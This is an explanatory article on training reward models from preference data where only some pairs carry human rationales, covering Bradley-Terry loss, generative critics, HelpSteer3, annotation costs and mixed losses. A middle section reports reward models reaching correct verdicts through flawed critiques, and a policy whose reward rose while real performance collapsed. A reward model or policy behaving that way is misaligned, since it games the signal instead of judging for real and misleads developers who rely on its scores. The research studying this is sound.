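# Training reward models when only some preference data comes with reasons

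## What does a rationale add to a preference label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using human judgments about their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model is then trained using those predictions. Developers rely on reward models wherever no program can check an answer, as when the task is to write an engaging story. The reward model's training data usually record only which of two answers somebody preferred. In a few datasets the person also wrote a sentence or two about why, but writing takes time and money, so most comparisons have no explanation. Developers therefore need to decide how to use the comparisons without explanations, and to find out whether a reward model can learn anything from the explanations that it can't learn from the choices.

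### Preference pairs and reward models

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the better one. The label is relative, so, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, both responses may be wrong and the chosen one only less so. The label is also coarse. In some early work, annotators graded the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each grade to a binary signal before training the reward model.

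A rationale is a written explanation, by a person or a model, of why one response is better than another. Much of the research on rationales uses HelpSteer3, an open dataset of 40,476 pairs that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair, choosing one of six grades that ranged from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. For each pair, the team kept the three grades that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three still differed widely, and otherwise averaged them into one overall preference. The rationales can't be averaged this way, so a single HelpSteer3 label may have three rationales, each about a different fault.

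The classic kind of reward model is scalar. It reads a prompt $x$ and one response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. To learn such numbers from comparisons, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

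Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other one, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Both values depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

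A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses together, writes a critique of the strengths and faults of both, and then gives a verdict, A or B. Reasoning before deciding is meant to improve the verdict. People can also read the critique to see what the verdict is supposedly based on.

### One pair and the explanations it leaves open

Suppose a prompt asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Response A is one sentence giving the time as about eight minutes and twenty seconds. Response B opens by praising the question, gives the time as about eight minutes, and adds that the light travels some 150 million kilometres at 300,000 kilometres per hour. The annotator marks A as better, with the rationale "B gives the speed of light per hour instead of per second, which outweighs its extra detail." At that speed the journey would take almost three weeks,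 but the error is easy to miss because B's main figure is correct.

At least three explanations fit the label. A is shorter, A is plainer in tone, and A contains no error. Somebody who sees only the label can't tell which of these moved the annotator. Her rationale rules out length, because she counts the extra detail in B's favour and would apparently have chosen B had the unit been right. It also rules out tone as the main reason, although her silence about tone doesn't prove that it had no effect. That leaves accuracy, and the rationale also identifies the error, a wrong unit in one clause of B.

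A small calculation shows what a scalar model does with the label alone. Describe each response by its length, its chattiness and its accuracy, and let the score be a weighted sum of the three. Subtracting B's features from A's gives a difference of $(-1, -1, +1)$. With all weights at zero the responses tie, and the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the weights in the direction of exactly that difference:

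$$\Delta w \;\propto\; \big(1 - \sigma(0)\big)\,(-1, -1, +1) = (-0.5, -0.5, +0.5)$$

The reward model therefore learns to penalize length and friendliness as strongly as it rewards accuracy. When it scores a long correct answer and a short wrong one in the same tone, the penalty for length cancels the reward for accuracy, and the two answers get equal scores.

More preference pairs help only to the extent that irrelevant features even out, with long answers winning some pairs and short answers winning others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), better known as RM-NLHF, describes two ways in which they may not. On a single pair, the model has to rely on patterns from similar pairs because nothing in the pair itself identifies the deciding quality. Across the dataset, if most of the better responses happen to be detailed or polite, the model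 gives more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, including on pairs where neither matters. Preference data is known to have such biases, and Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among them. A rationale identifies the quality that decided a particular pair, so the model depends less on irrelevant features averaging out across the data.

A generative reward model can have the same problem even though it has to state its reasons, because those reasons can be bad. One bad reason is "factual questions deserve short answers", which sounds reasonable and yields the right verdict on the sunlight pair. *RightDiff* (2026) warns that a model can turn a shallow difference between two responses into a plausible general standard in this way.

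### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward: 1 if the verdict matches the label, 0 if it doesn't. The usual algorithm in research on critiques is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's outputs with one another. For each preference pair the model writes a group of outputs, the training program gives each output $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the output's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward $\bar{R}$, measured in standard deviations $s$:

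$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms keep each update small and the model close to a reference version of itself. The details vary; *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts the mean but omits the division. If every output in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the pair provides no training signal.

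In a group of eight outputs on the sunlight pair, five end in the correct verdict, A, and three in B, so the mean reward is 0.625. Each correct output gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each wrong one about −1.29. Suppose two of the five correct outputs identified the unit error in their critiques, while the other three praised A for its brevity. GRPO applies the same +0.77 to every word of all five outputs, including the critiques, so it reinforces the praise of brevity as much as the discovery of the error. Outcome reward does not distinguish a real success from a spurious one, where a correct verdict follows a wrong or trivial critique.

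The same reward works well in mathematics because problems there can have many possible answers. If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right once in a thousand tries, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the reasoning was sound by about a thousand. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and a correct verdict only about doubles those odds. It raises them even less if the unsound critiques follow a feature, such as length, that tends to match the label. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both base their case for supervising critiques on this contrast. Mathematics datasets sometimes contain multiple-choice questions too, but developers can drop those or make them open-ended, which they can't do with comparisons of two responses.

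In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique. They had several models judge pairs from the HelpSteer3 validation set and checked whether each critique agreed with the human one. Among the correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 26.10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, an open generative reward model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they found the corresponding rate extremely low for every model. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so a verdict that contradicts the label is strong evidence that the critique is flawed. A correct verdict is weak evidence that the critique is sound.

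These percentages need some care because a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the critiques, rather than people reading them all. It was also one of the three models tested, and had the lowest rate. The results aren't fully comparable with those for mathematics either. On MATH-500, the judge compared a solution with a reference solution to check whether the steps were valid. On HelpSteer3, it measured how similar a critique was to what the human annotators had written, and a sound critique can differ from theirs.

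To test the judge's reliability, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the hand label on 36 of them when it assessed the critiques without a human rationale, and on 45 when it compared each critique's main arguments with those of the human rationale. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 24 to 42. Forty-nine cases is a small sample (45 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%), but a jump from 24 to 42 is hard to attribute to chance. This may also be the most direct answer to what a rationale adds, because the same judge was much better at telling good critiques from bad ones when it could compare them with a person's reasons.

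A second study suggests that the problem is real and that its size depends on how it is measured. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3, but had the newer Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments into one reference rationale and then judge whether each critique identified that rationale's decisive points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a spurious-success rate of 12.4%, less than half the RM-NLHF figure, while RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, had 59.0%. The judge was again checked on a small sample, this time of 53 critiques, where Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.90 against human annotators.

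The RRM-32B figure is too high for luck alone. If the model guessed whenever it failed to identify the real reason, it would be wrong about as often as right, so spurious successes would be roughly as common as errors. RRM-32B gave the wrong verdict on 25.3% of the pairs, but its spurious successes made up 59.0% of the 74.7% it got right, or about 44% of all pairs. Either the model used features that correlate with the label without being the reason for it, or the judge rejected sound critiques.

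The latter is a serious possibility, because one label can have several good reasons. On the sunlight pair, a critic might remark that A's time is more exact than B's. That's true and favours A, but it wouldn't match the annotator's rationale. Lai and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that strong models' low rates suggest the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. GPT-5 scored 11.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.5%, both in thinking mode, which gives the reply some support because neither model comes from the judge's family. But one model both wrote the references and applied them, and strong language models may agree with each other without agreeing with people.

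The strong models do less well on a stricter count. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the HelpSteer3 rationales into separate points and measured how many a model recovers when it may list only a few reasons, for instance five. The best of 19 models recovered only around 0.4 of the human points. In one case, the prompt asked for short advertisements for something named Tips, mentioning playing in advance, with a limit of 100. The human checklist had four points: response A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the character limit, while response B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose B, but o3 matched three of the four points and o3-mini matched none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emoji as a strength and credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking any lengths.

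The evidence so far suggests that it matters why a reward model is right, because training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model actually rewards. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model against two reward models with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). Reward climbed steadily in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. The rate of spurious success was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The two reward models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that accuracy on labels can miss something important.

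More training on labels doesn't reliably fix the critiques either. When the same group trained Qwen3-14B with outcome reward alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious-success rate also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The spurious-success rate of the smaller Qwen3-8B barely changed, going from 45.8% to 44.6%.

### Annotated and label-only pairs

In the mixed-data setting the preference pairs fall into two sets. Write $l$ for the label and $h$ for a human rationale. The annotated set and the label-only set are then

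$$D_H = \{(x, y_A, y_B, l, h)\}, \qquad D_O = \{(x, y_A, y_B, l)\}$$

and $D_O$ is much the larger. Coverage is the share of all pairs that carry a human rationale, $|D_H| / (|D_H| + |D_O|)$. Li and colleagues work with 12,000 annotated and 48,000 label-only pairs, a coverage of 20%. The main RM-NLHF experiment has 36,255 annotated pairs out of 164,062, or 22%, and relies on an auxiliary model to score critiques on the rest. The aim in both cases is a reward model that reaches the right verdict for sound reasons on every kind of pair, including the kinds for which no person ever gave a reason.

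This looks like semi-supervised learning, and Wang and colleagues even refer to $D_O$ as "unlabeled" in places. The word is misleading. In ordinary semi-supervised learning a few examples have labels and the rest are bare inputs, so the thing that the model must predict is itself missing. Here every pair has its label. What $D_O$ lacks is the step in between. For a generative reward model that writes a critique $c$ before its verdict, the probability of the correct verdict is a sum over all the critiques it might write:

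$$P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)\, P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, c)$$

A label-only pair trains the model to make this sum large, no matter which critiques supply the probability. Those critiques might praise brevity or point out the wrong unit. The label carries at most one bit of information, which concerns the total. A human rationale gives information about the individual terms, because it shows which critiques are closer to what the person had in mind.

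Unlike in semi-supervised learning, every pair has a label, so a developer can compute an outcome reward on every pair and discard any critique that leads to the wrong verdict without asking a person. But the developer can't directly rank the remaining critiques on $D_O$.

The rationales also aren't missing at random. In both mixtures, all the human rationales come from HelpSteer3, while the label-only pairs come mostly from other datasets on subjects such as mathematics, code and safety. The RM-NLHF mixture includes about 16,000 label-only pairs from safety datasets, but HelpSteer3 was filtered to remove potentially unsafe prompts. The model therefore has to judge critiques on those safety pairs after seeing almost no human rationales on the subject.

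## What does it cost to collect a human rationale?

Methods for mixed data start from the premise that human rationales are expensive. In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues say most datasets have only labels because costs are high and good annotations are hard to get, and they cite NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 paper. But that paper's account of annotators' pay gives no hourly rate or price per pair. It says only that one vendor, Scale AI, sets pay by project, expertise and local living costs, and that the other, Translated, pays at least the local minimum wage. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data in general at about $500,000, but doesn't say how many pairs that buys or how much written reasons would add.

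Without prices, the best evidence of cost is annotation time, specifically the time to give a label with a reason divided by the time to give a label alone. If this ratio is 2, adding a reason takes as long as labelling another pair, and if it is 1.1, adding a reason takes a tenth as long. Two older studies measured this ratio, though neither used preference pairs or asked for free text.

### How much time a reason adds

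Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people classify film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that supported their choice. They timed four annotators, two paid students (A1 and A2) and two of the paper's co-authors (AX and AY). Each annotator labelled 50 reviews without highlighting and another 50 with highlighting. The times below are converted to seconds per kilobyte of review text.

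| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Phrases per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| A2 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| AX | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| AY | 25 | 61 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Three of the four annotators took very roughly twice as long when they also highlighted rationales. A2 took four and a half times as long, partly because A2 was the fastest at labelling alone, so any added time produced a larger ratio. AY added more time than A2 in absolute terms. A year later, in *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Zaidan and Eisner summarised the result as only a doubling of annotation time, which is about right for three annotators but understates the increase for A2.

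The overhead could easily have been higher, since the annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. Zaidan and colleagues explain that an annotator must find some evidence to choose a label at all, so highlighting mostly adds the work of marking it. Their timings support this. In a third condition, the annotators received the correct label and only highlighted, and all four took less time to label and highlight together than to do the two tasks separately. The researchers also considered film reviews close to a worst case, because a whole document with many relevant phrases yields only one binary label.

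McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), expected a similar doubling but found almost no increase. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to grade how relevant a web page was to a search query. In one version of the task, workers also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support the grade. In a pilot, the researchers paid 5 cents for the plain version and 10 cents for the version with a rationale. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took about equally long on both, so in the main study the researchers paid 5 cents for either. In that study, experienced workers averaged 27 seconds without a rationale and 29 seconds with one, a ratio of 1.07.

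That figure applies only to the 8% of workers who completed 20 or more tasks, though they produced about half of the judgments. Times fell with practice in both versions, but more slowly when workers had to supply an excerpt. Selection may also have lowered the figure, since both versions paid the same and workers who found the excerpts slow had a good reason to leave before they counted as experienced. So 1.07 is probably what a settled workforce achieves on an easy form of rationale, and something nearer 2 is a safer guess for people still learning the task or marking many passages.

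### How NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer3 rationales

HelpSteer3 required annotators who could write their reasons, often on technical subjects. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for other languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, work experience in software engineering for coding prompts, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They were allowed to check facts with a search engine, but not with a chatbot.

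Annotators wrote the short reason for their preference at the end of a much longer task. According to the guidelines, an annotator first decided whether the prompt was suitable, then rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Twelve tick boxes per response covered specific faults, such as missing information or repetition. The annotator then wrote 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response, without mentioning the other one. Finally, the annotator graded the preference and justified it in 10 to 50 words.

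This makes the cost of the short reason hard to isolate, even for someone who knows the total cost. Annotators had already written their views on each response, so in the last sentence or two they mainly had to state which difference mattered most. A developer who asks for the short reason alone might pay less in total, but annotators who hadn't first written about each response probably wouldn't give the same reason.

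It also isn't clear that these annotators had as much practice as McDonnell's experienced workers, who had done at least 20 tasks on Mechanical Turk. With three to five judgments on each of the dataset's 40,476 pairs, the 6,400 annotators would have averaged between 19 and 32 judgments each. The actual average was higher, because they also judged pairs that the team discarded.

Some of what the annotators wrote never reached the dataset. Besides the pairs with widely differing grades, the team removed every pair for which even one annotator considered both responses invalid. When five people judged a pair that was kept, the team still dropped the two outlying judgments, so up to two fifths of the paid work on that pair was discarded. Agreement in the remaining data is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 overall, ranging from 0.86 for the multilingual pairs to 0.90 for code. Kappa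 is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. But the filters removed the cases that would have lowered the figure, and Wang and colleagues list filtering among the reasons it is high.

The kappa also measures agreement on grades, and people can agree on a grade for different reasons. In the film-review study, any two annotators chose the same label 92% to 97% of the time, but only 40% to 80% of the phrases one annotator highlighted overlapped with something the other had highlighted, depending on the pair. Collecting one rationale per preference pair is cheaper than collecting three, but it misses some of the reasons other people would have given.

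The finished dataset has 18,638 general pairs, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science and mathematics. NVIDIA released it under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution, so anyone can download the human rationales for free. Coverage of about 20% in published experiments reflects how many free rationales were available more than how many a developer would choose if paying for them.

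### Expertise, checking and processing

The cost of a rationale depends on the annotator's expertise as well as the time spent writing. Experts cost more per minute, and relying on them can cause delays. Lambert reports that buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. But most of this cost applies to labels too, because a person who can't see the bug in a program can't reliably choose the better program. Expertise therefore raises the dollar cost of a rationale without necessarily changing the ratio of that cost to the cost of a bare label.

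The expense may also recur. As Lambert explains, preference data works best when the responses come from the developer's current family of models, so teams keep buying new batches. A rationale about a wrong unit in one particular response goes out of date along with the response. (The HelpSteer3 responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.)

The biggest disadvantage of free text seems to be quality control. Software can average grades and flag outliers, but somebody has to read a paragraph to know whether it makes sense. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier work by Omar Alonso in which requiring open-ended comments led many workers to submit unhelpful text that was hard to remove automatically. They chose pasted excerpts partly because a program can check whether an excerpt appears on the page and has the right length. They could also use the excerpts to find bad judgments.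 When they dropped judgments whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, the accuracy of the five-worker consensus rose from 92% to 96%.

A second person can review the rationale, but in the same study a reviewer who saw the first worker's grade and excerpt took 26 seconds, about as long as judging the page from scratch. Judgments with a rationale were 80% accurate without review and 85% accurate with one review each. Since 2016, buyers have also had to check whether a chatbot wrote the text. Both HelpSteer3 vendors took measures against chatbot-written text.

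Using a rationale also costs money after it has been collected. A scalar reward model can train on a label directly, but RM-NLHF needs an external language model to compare each critique the reward model generates with the human one, in every training run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge in the researchers' hand-labelled test, cost $15 per million tokens. They chose GPT-5 mini, which was nearly as accurate and cost $2. GPT-4o mini cost only $0.60, but was right on 36 of the 49 critiques.

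A rough calculation suggests that this is the smallest of the costs. The main RM-NLHF experiment has 36,255 annotated pairs. If each pair has eight critiques and each comparison uses 1,000 billed tokens, one pass through the data takes 290 million tokens. That would cost about $580 with GPT-5 mini, or 1.6 cents per pair, and about $4,350 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 12 cents per pair. The token count is a guess, and a model that reasons at length before answering could use several times as many. Even so, a specialist probably could not read two responses and write a careful reason for a few cents.

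### Cheaper forms of reason

A reason doesn't have to be a paragraph. The examples below show the main forms for the sunlight pair, where response B gave the speed of light per hour instead of per second.

| Form | What the annotator adds | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked attribute | A tick for "contains incorrect information" against B | By program, comparing ticks across annotators |
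| Highlighted phrase | "300,000 kilometres per hour", marked in B | By program, comparing overlap |
| Pasted excerpt | The whole sentence that contains the error | By program, searching the response for it |
| One or two sentences | "B gives the speed of light per hour instead of per second, which outweighs its extra detail." | By reading |
| Full critique | A paragraph on the strengths and faults of each response | By reading, at greater length |

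The tick is the quickest, but it records only that B contains an error somewhere, so a reward model could still attribute the error to the wrong clause. The highlight shows where the error is, but the reader has to work out what is wrong. Neither can record that the error outweighed the extra detail, which was the part of the annotator's reason that ruled out length as the explanation for the preference.

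Highlights and excerpts are also poorly suited to omissions, because when a response leaves something out, there is no phrase to mark. McDonnell and colleagues dealt with a similar problem on Mechanical Turk. They told workers to type a fixed phrase whenever the text of a page didn't support their judgment, for instance because the page was mostly pictures, and workers used it in about 10% of cases. A tick box for missing information works well for omissions, so ticks and highlights together might recover much of what a written sentence conveys, at least for faults the form's designers anticipated.

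A rough estimate suggests that labeling a preference pair and writing a short reason takes about 1.5 times as long as labeling it alone, while writing two full critiques raises the total to between 2 and 7 times as long. The average HelpSteer3 pair has about 2,600 characters of context and two responses of about 1,700 characters each. That is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The average reason has 215 characters, or about 36 words, and would take just under two minutes to write at 20 words a minute. Two critiques of 50 to 250 words each would take between 5 and 25 minutes. The reading and writing speeds are assumptions, and time spent checking facts would lower all the ratios because a label alone requires it too.

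Shorter reasons lose some information. HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's previous dataset, did not limit reasons to one or two sentences, and they averaged 483 characters. Wang and colleagues counted how many reasons in each dataset contained a word associated with a given quality. For correctness, the share fell from 67.7% in HelpSteer2 to 49.4% in HelpSteer3, and for verbosity it fell from 46.5% to 31.2%. They attribute these drops to the shorter texts. Annotators wrote less than half as much, but the share of reasons mentioning correctness fell by only about a quarter. This is weak evidence that short reasons convey more for the amount of writing required, because the prompts also changed between the datasets and a keyword count doesn't distinguish precise observations from vague ones.

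### Does asking for a reason improve the label?

If having to explain a choice makes people choose more carefully, part of the money spent on a rationale goes toward a better label. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) presents rationales mainly as a way to deal with quality that is otherwise hard to measure and enforce. The idea is that a careless worker can click a grade at random, but inventing a plausible reason for it takes about as much effort as doing the job.

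The 2016 study's evidence is strong for the setting it covers. The researchers reduced workers' grades to relevant or not relevant and compared them with those of professional assessors. A single worker was right 65% of the time without a rationale and 80% of the time with one. For a consensus of five workers, accuracy rose from 86% to 92%. Agreement between workers also rose, from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.79. These gains came just from asking for rationales, because this part of the analysis ignored their content. Asking also saved money, since three workers who gave rationales came close to 90% accuracy for 15 cents, while five workers without rationales reached 86% for 25 cents.

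Preference data would probably benefit less. The study didn't screen its workers, so asking for an excerpt may have improved the results by driving away careless people rather than by making anyone think harder. Vendors of preference data already test annotators and remove those who do poorly. The gain was also much smaller for five combined judgments than for a single one, and HelpSteer3 combines three. HelpSteer3 can't settle the question because all its annotators had to give reasons, which leaves no comparison group. A fairly simple direct test would be to give the same trained annotators preference pairs with and without the request for a reason, record the time they take, and compare both sets of labels with an expert panel's.

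## What happens if each pair is trained only on what it carries?

The simplest way to use both sets is to train on every label and add a second loss for the pairs that have a rationale. Nobody has to generate anything for the label-only pairs, and nothing the annotators wrote goes to waste. Write $m_i = 1$ if pair $i$ has a human rationale and $m_i = 0$ if it doesn't. The loss over $N$ pairs is then

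$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell_{\text{label}}(i) + \gamma\, m_i\, \ell_{\text{rationale}}(i)\Big]$$

The label loss can be the Bradley-Terry loss or any other loss that needs only the choice. The rationale loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's text. The factor $m_i$, called a mask, removes the rationale loss for pairs without a rationale. On the sunlight pair, the label trains the model to prefer A, and the rationale trains it to produce the sentence about the wrong unit. On pairs from $D_O$, the model learns only the preference, so rationales can help with those pairs only through the parameters that both losses share.

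The weight $\gamma$ sets how much a rationale counts relative to a label, but its effect depends on how the rationale loss is averaged. A model that can't decide between A and B has a label loss of 0.69. Suppose the rationale is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model gives each token a probability of 0.25. The rationale loss is then 27.7, forty times the label loss. If only 20% of pairs have rationales, the average over all pairs is still eight times the label loss. Averaging over tokens instead of summing lowers the rationale loss on this pair to 1.39 and its average over all pairs to 0.28, well below the label loss. Dividing by the number of annotated pairs instead of all pairs would make that average five times as large. The size of a loss is only a rough guide to how strongly it changes the model, but $\gamma = 1$ could clearly mean that the labels hardly matter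 or that the rationales hardly matter. A developer would have to tune $\gamma$ on held-out pairs, and probably again whenever coverage changes.

Researchers have also trained text classifiers with rationales for only some examples. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) built models that select the sentences supporting a label, then predict the label from those sentences alone. When people had marked the supporting sentences in 25% of the training examples, the models could match the accuracy of a model that read the full text. This is encouraging because 25% is close to the 20% coverage discussed here. However, their predictor saw only the selected sentences, so a better selection directly affected the prediction. The masked loss above doesn't guarantee such a connection between the reason and the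 choice.

### Adding rationales to direct preference optimization

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, derive a loss of this kind for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the trained model $\pi_\theta$ makes it than a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and it puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. With a mask added, the loss on one pair becomes

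$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \gamma\, m_i \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x,\, y^+ \succ y^-)$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may move from the reference. The original loss has no $m_i$ because it didn't need one. The researchers took 12,000 training pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback, and had a language model write a rationale for every pair. Their models beat plain DPO in more than 60% of comparisons on both datasets, but with machine-written rationales and full coverage, so the result isn't evidence about human rationales or about the masked version.

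The derivation does support masking, though. It starts by splitting the joint probability of a preference and a rationale into two factors:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-,\, h \mid x) = P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)\; P(h \mid x,\, y^+ \succ y^-)$$

Taking negative logarithms gives the two terms of the loss, with $\gamma = 1$. If the rationale is missing, we can sum over every rationale a person might have written. The second factor then sums to 1, leaving only the label term. Under this model, it is therefore correct to drop the rationale loss on $D_O$, at least when the rationale is missing for a reason visible in the pair, such as its subject. This would be less safe if annotators tended to skip the rationale when they couldn't put their reason into words.

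The second factor also reveals a weakness, because the model learns to explain a choice after being told what the choice was. It could keep giving short answers higher scores and still produce a good sentence about the wrong unit when asked why A won. Learning to explain may well improve the scores, because both tasks use the same parameters, but the loss doesn't require the score to depend on the explanation.

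Just and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, and argue that informative rationales tighten it. Two of the assumptions fit mixed data poorly. In the proof, the model is given the rationale before it predicts the preference, but a reward model in use has no human rationale. The bound also loosens by however much information the rationale contains beyond the label, and a sentence that identifies a particular error contains a lot. The theorem is therefore strongest for reasons that add little beyond which response won, which are the ones a developer would be least inclined to pay for.

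### Imitating human critiques

A generative reward model writes its critique before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on the critique. The most direct way to use human rationales with such a model is to train it to reproduce the human critique and then the correct verdict. Li and colleagues tried this as a baseline for EnGRICH. They fine-tuned two open models on the 12,000 annotated pairs for three passes and tested them on seven benchmarks that check whether a reward model picks the better response.

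The average score fell from 62.91 to 61.41 for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, but rose from 63.10 to 65.20 for the larger Gemma3-12B. The results differed most on RewardBench 2, which covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following instructions. Qwen3-4B dropped from 52.34 to 46.23, while Gemma3-12B rose from 44.14 to 52.90. RewardBench 2 somewhat exaggerates changes, because a model gets credit for an example only if it prefers the right response in three separate comparisons. But even on HelpSteer3, the source of the critiques, Qwen3-4B hardly improved, from 72.07 to 72.23.

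Copying the human rationales made the smaller model worse, but it could still learn from them, so the annotated pairs don't seem to be the problem. Li and colleagues also used the same pairs for a reinforcement learning method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, in which the model writes its own critiques and is rewarded for those that match the human reasons. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.86 and Gemma3-12B averaged 66.60.

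One plausible explanation is that a human critique gives a conclusion without the work behind it. The HelpSteer3 annotators could look things up before writing that a date was wrong or that a function would crash. A model that learns to imitate their critiques practices asserting that there is an error but gets little practice finding one. A larger model may know enough to connect the assertion with the evidence, which would fit the difference between Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Two models from different families aren't enough to establish that size was the cause.

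This baseline ignored the 48,000 label-only pairs, and it isn't obvious how imitation could include them. If the target text on $D_O$ were only a verdict, the model would learn to skip the critique on four fifths of its data. The alternative is to leave the critique unspecified and train only for the correct verdict, which brings back the outcome reward and its problem of spurious success.

### The same critique, rewarded on one pair and punished on another

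In reinforcement learning, training each pair on what it carries means adding a process reward, a reward for the quality of the critique, wherever a human rationale makes it possible to compute one. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues combine it with the outcome reward in the same way:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

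Here $q$ is the quality of the critique, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the process reward. A critique that leads to the wrong verdict gets no credit however good it looks, a rule known as outcome gating. A label-only pair has no $q$, so every correct verdict gets a reward of 1.

Suppose a model writes four outputs on the sunlight pair. Two find the unit error and choose A, one praises A for its brevity and chooses A, and one chooses B. Let $\lambda = 1$, and let $q = 1$ for the first two critiques and $q = 0$ for the one about brevity. The table shows the rewards and advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, if the pair is in $D_H$ and if it is in $D_O$.

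| Output | Reward in $D_H$ | Advantage in $D_H$ | Reward in $D_O$ | Advantage in $D_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the unit error, chooses A | 2 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Finds the unit error, chooses A | 2 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Praises brevity, chooses A | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Chooses B | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Training makes the praise of brevity less likely if the pair has a rationale and more likely if the rationale is missing. The output is the same in both cases, and nothing in the model's input shows whether someone wrote a rationale for the pair.

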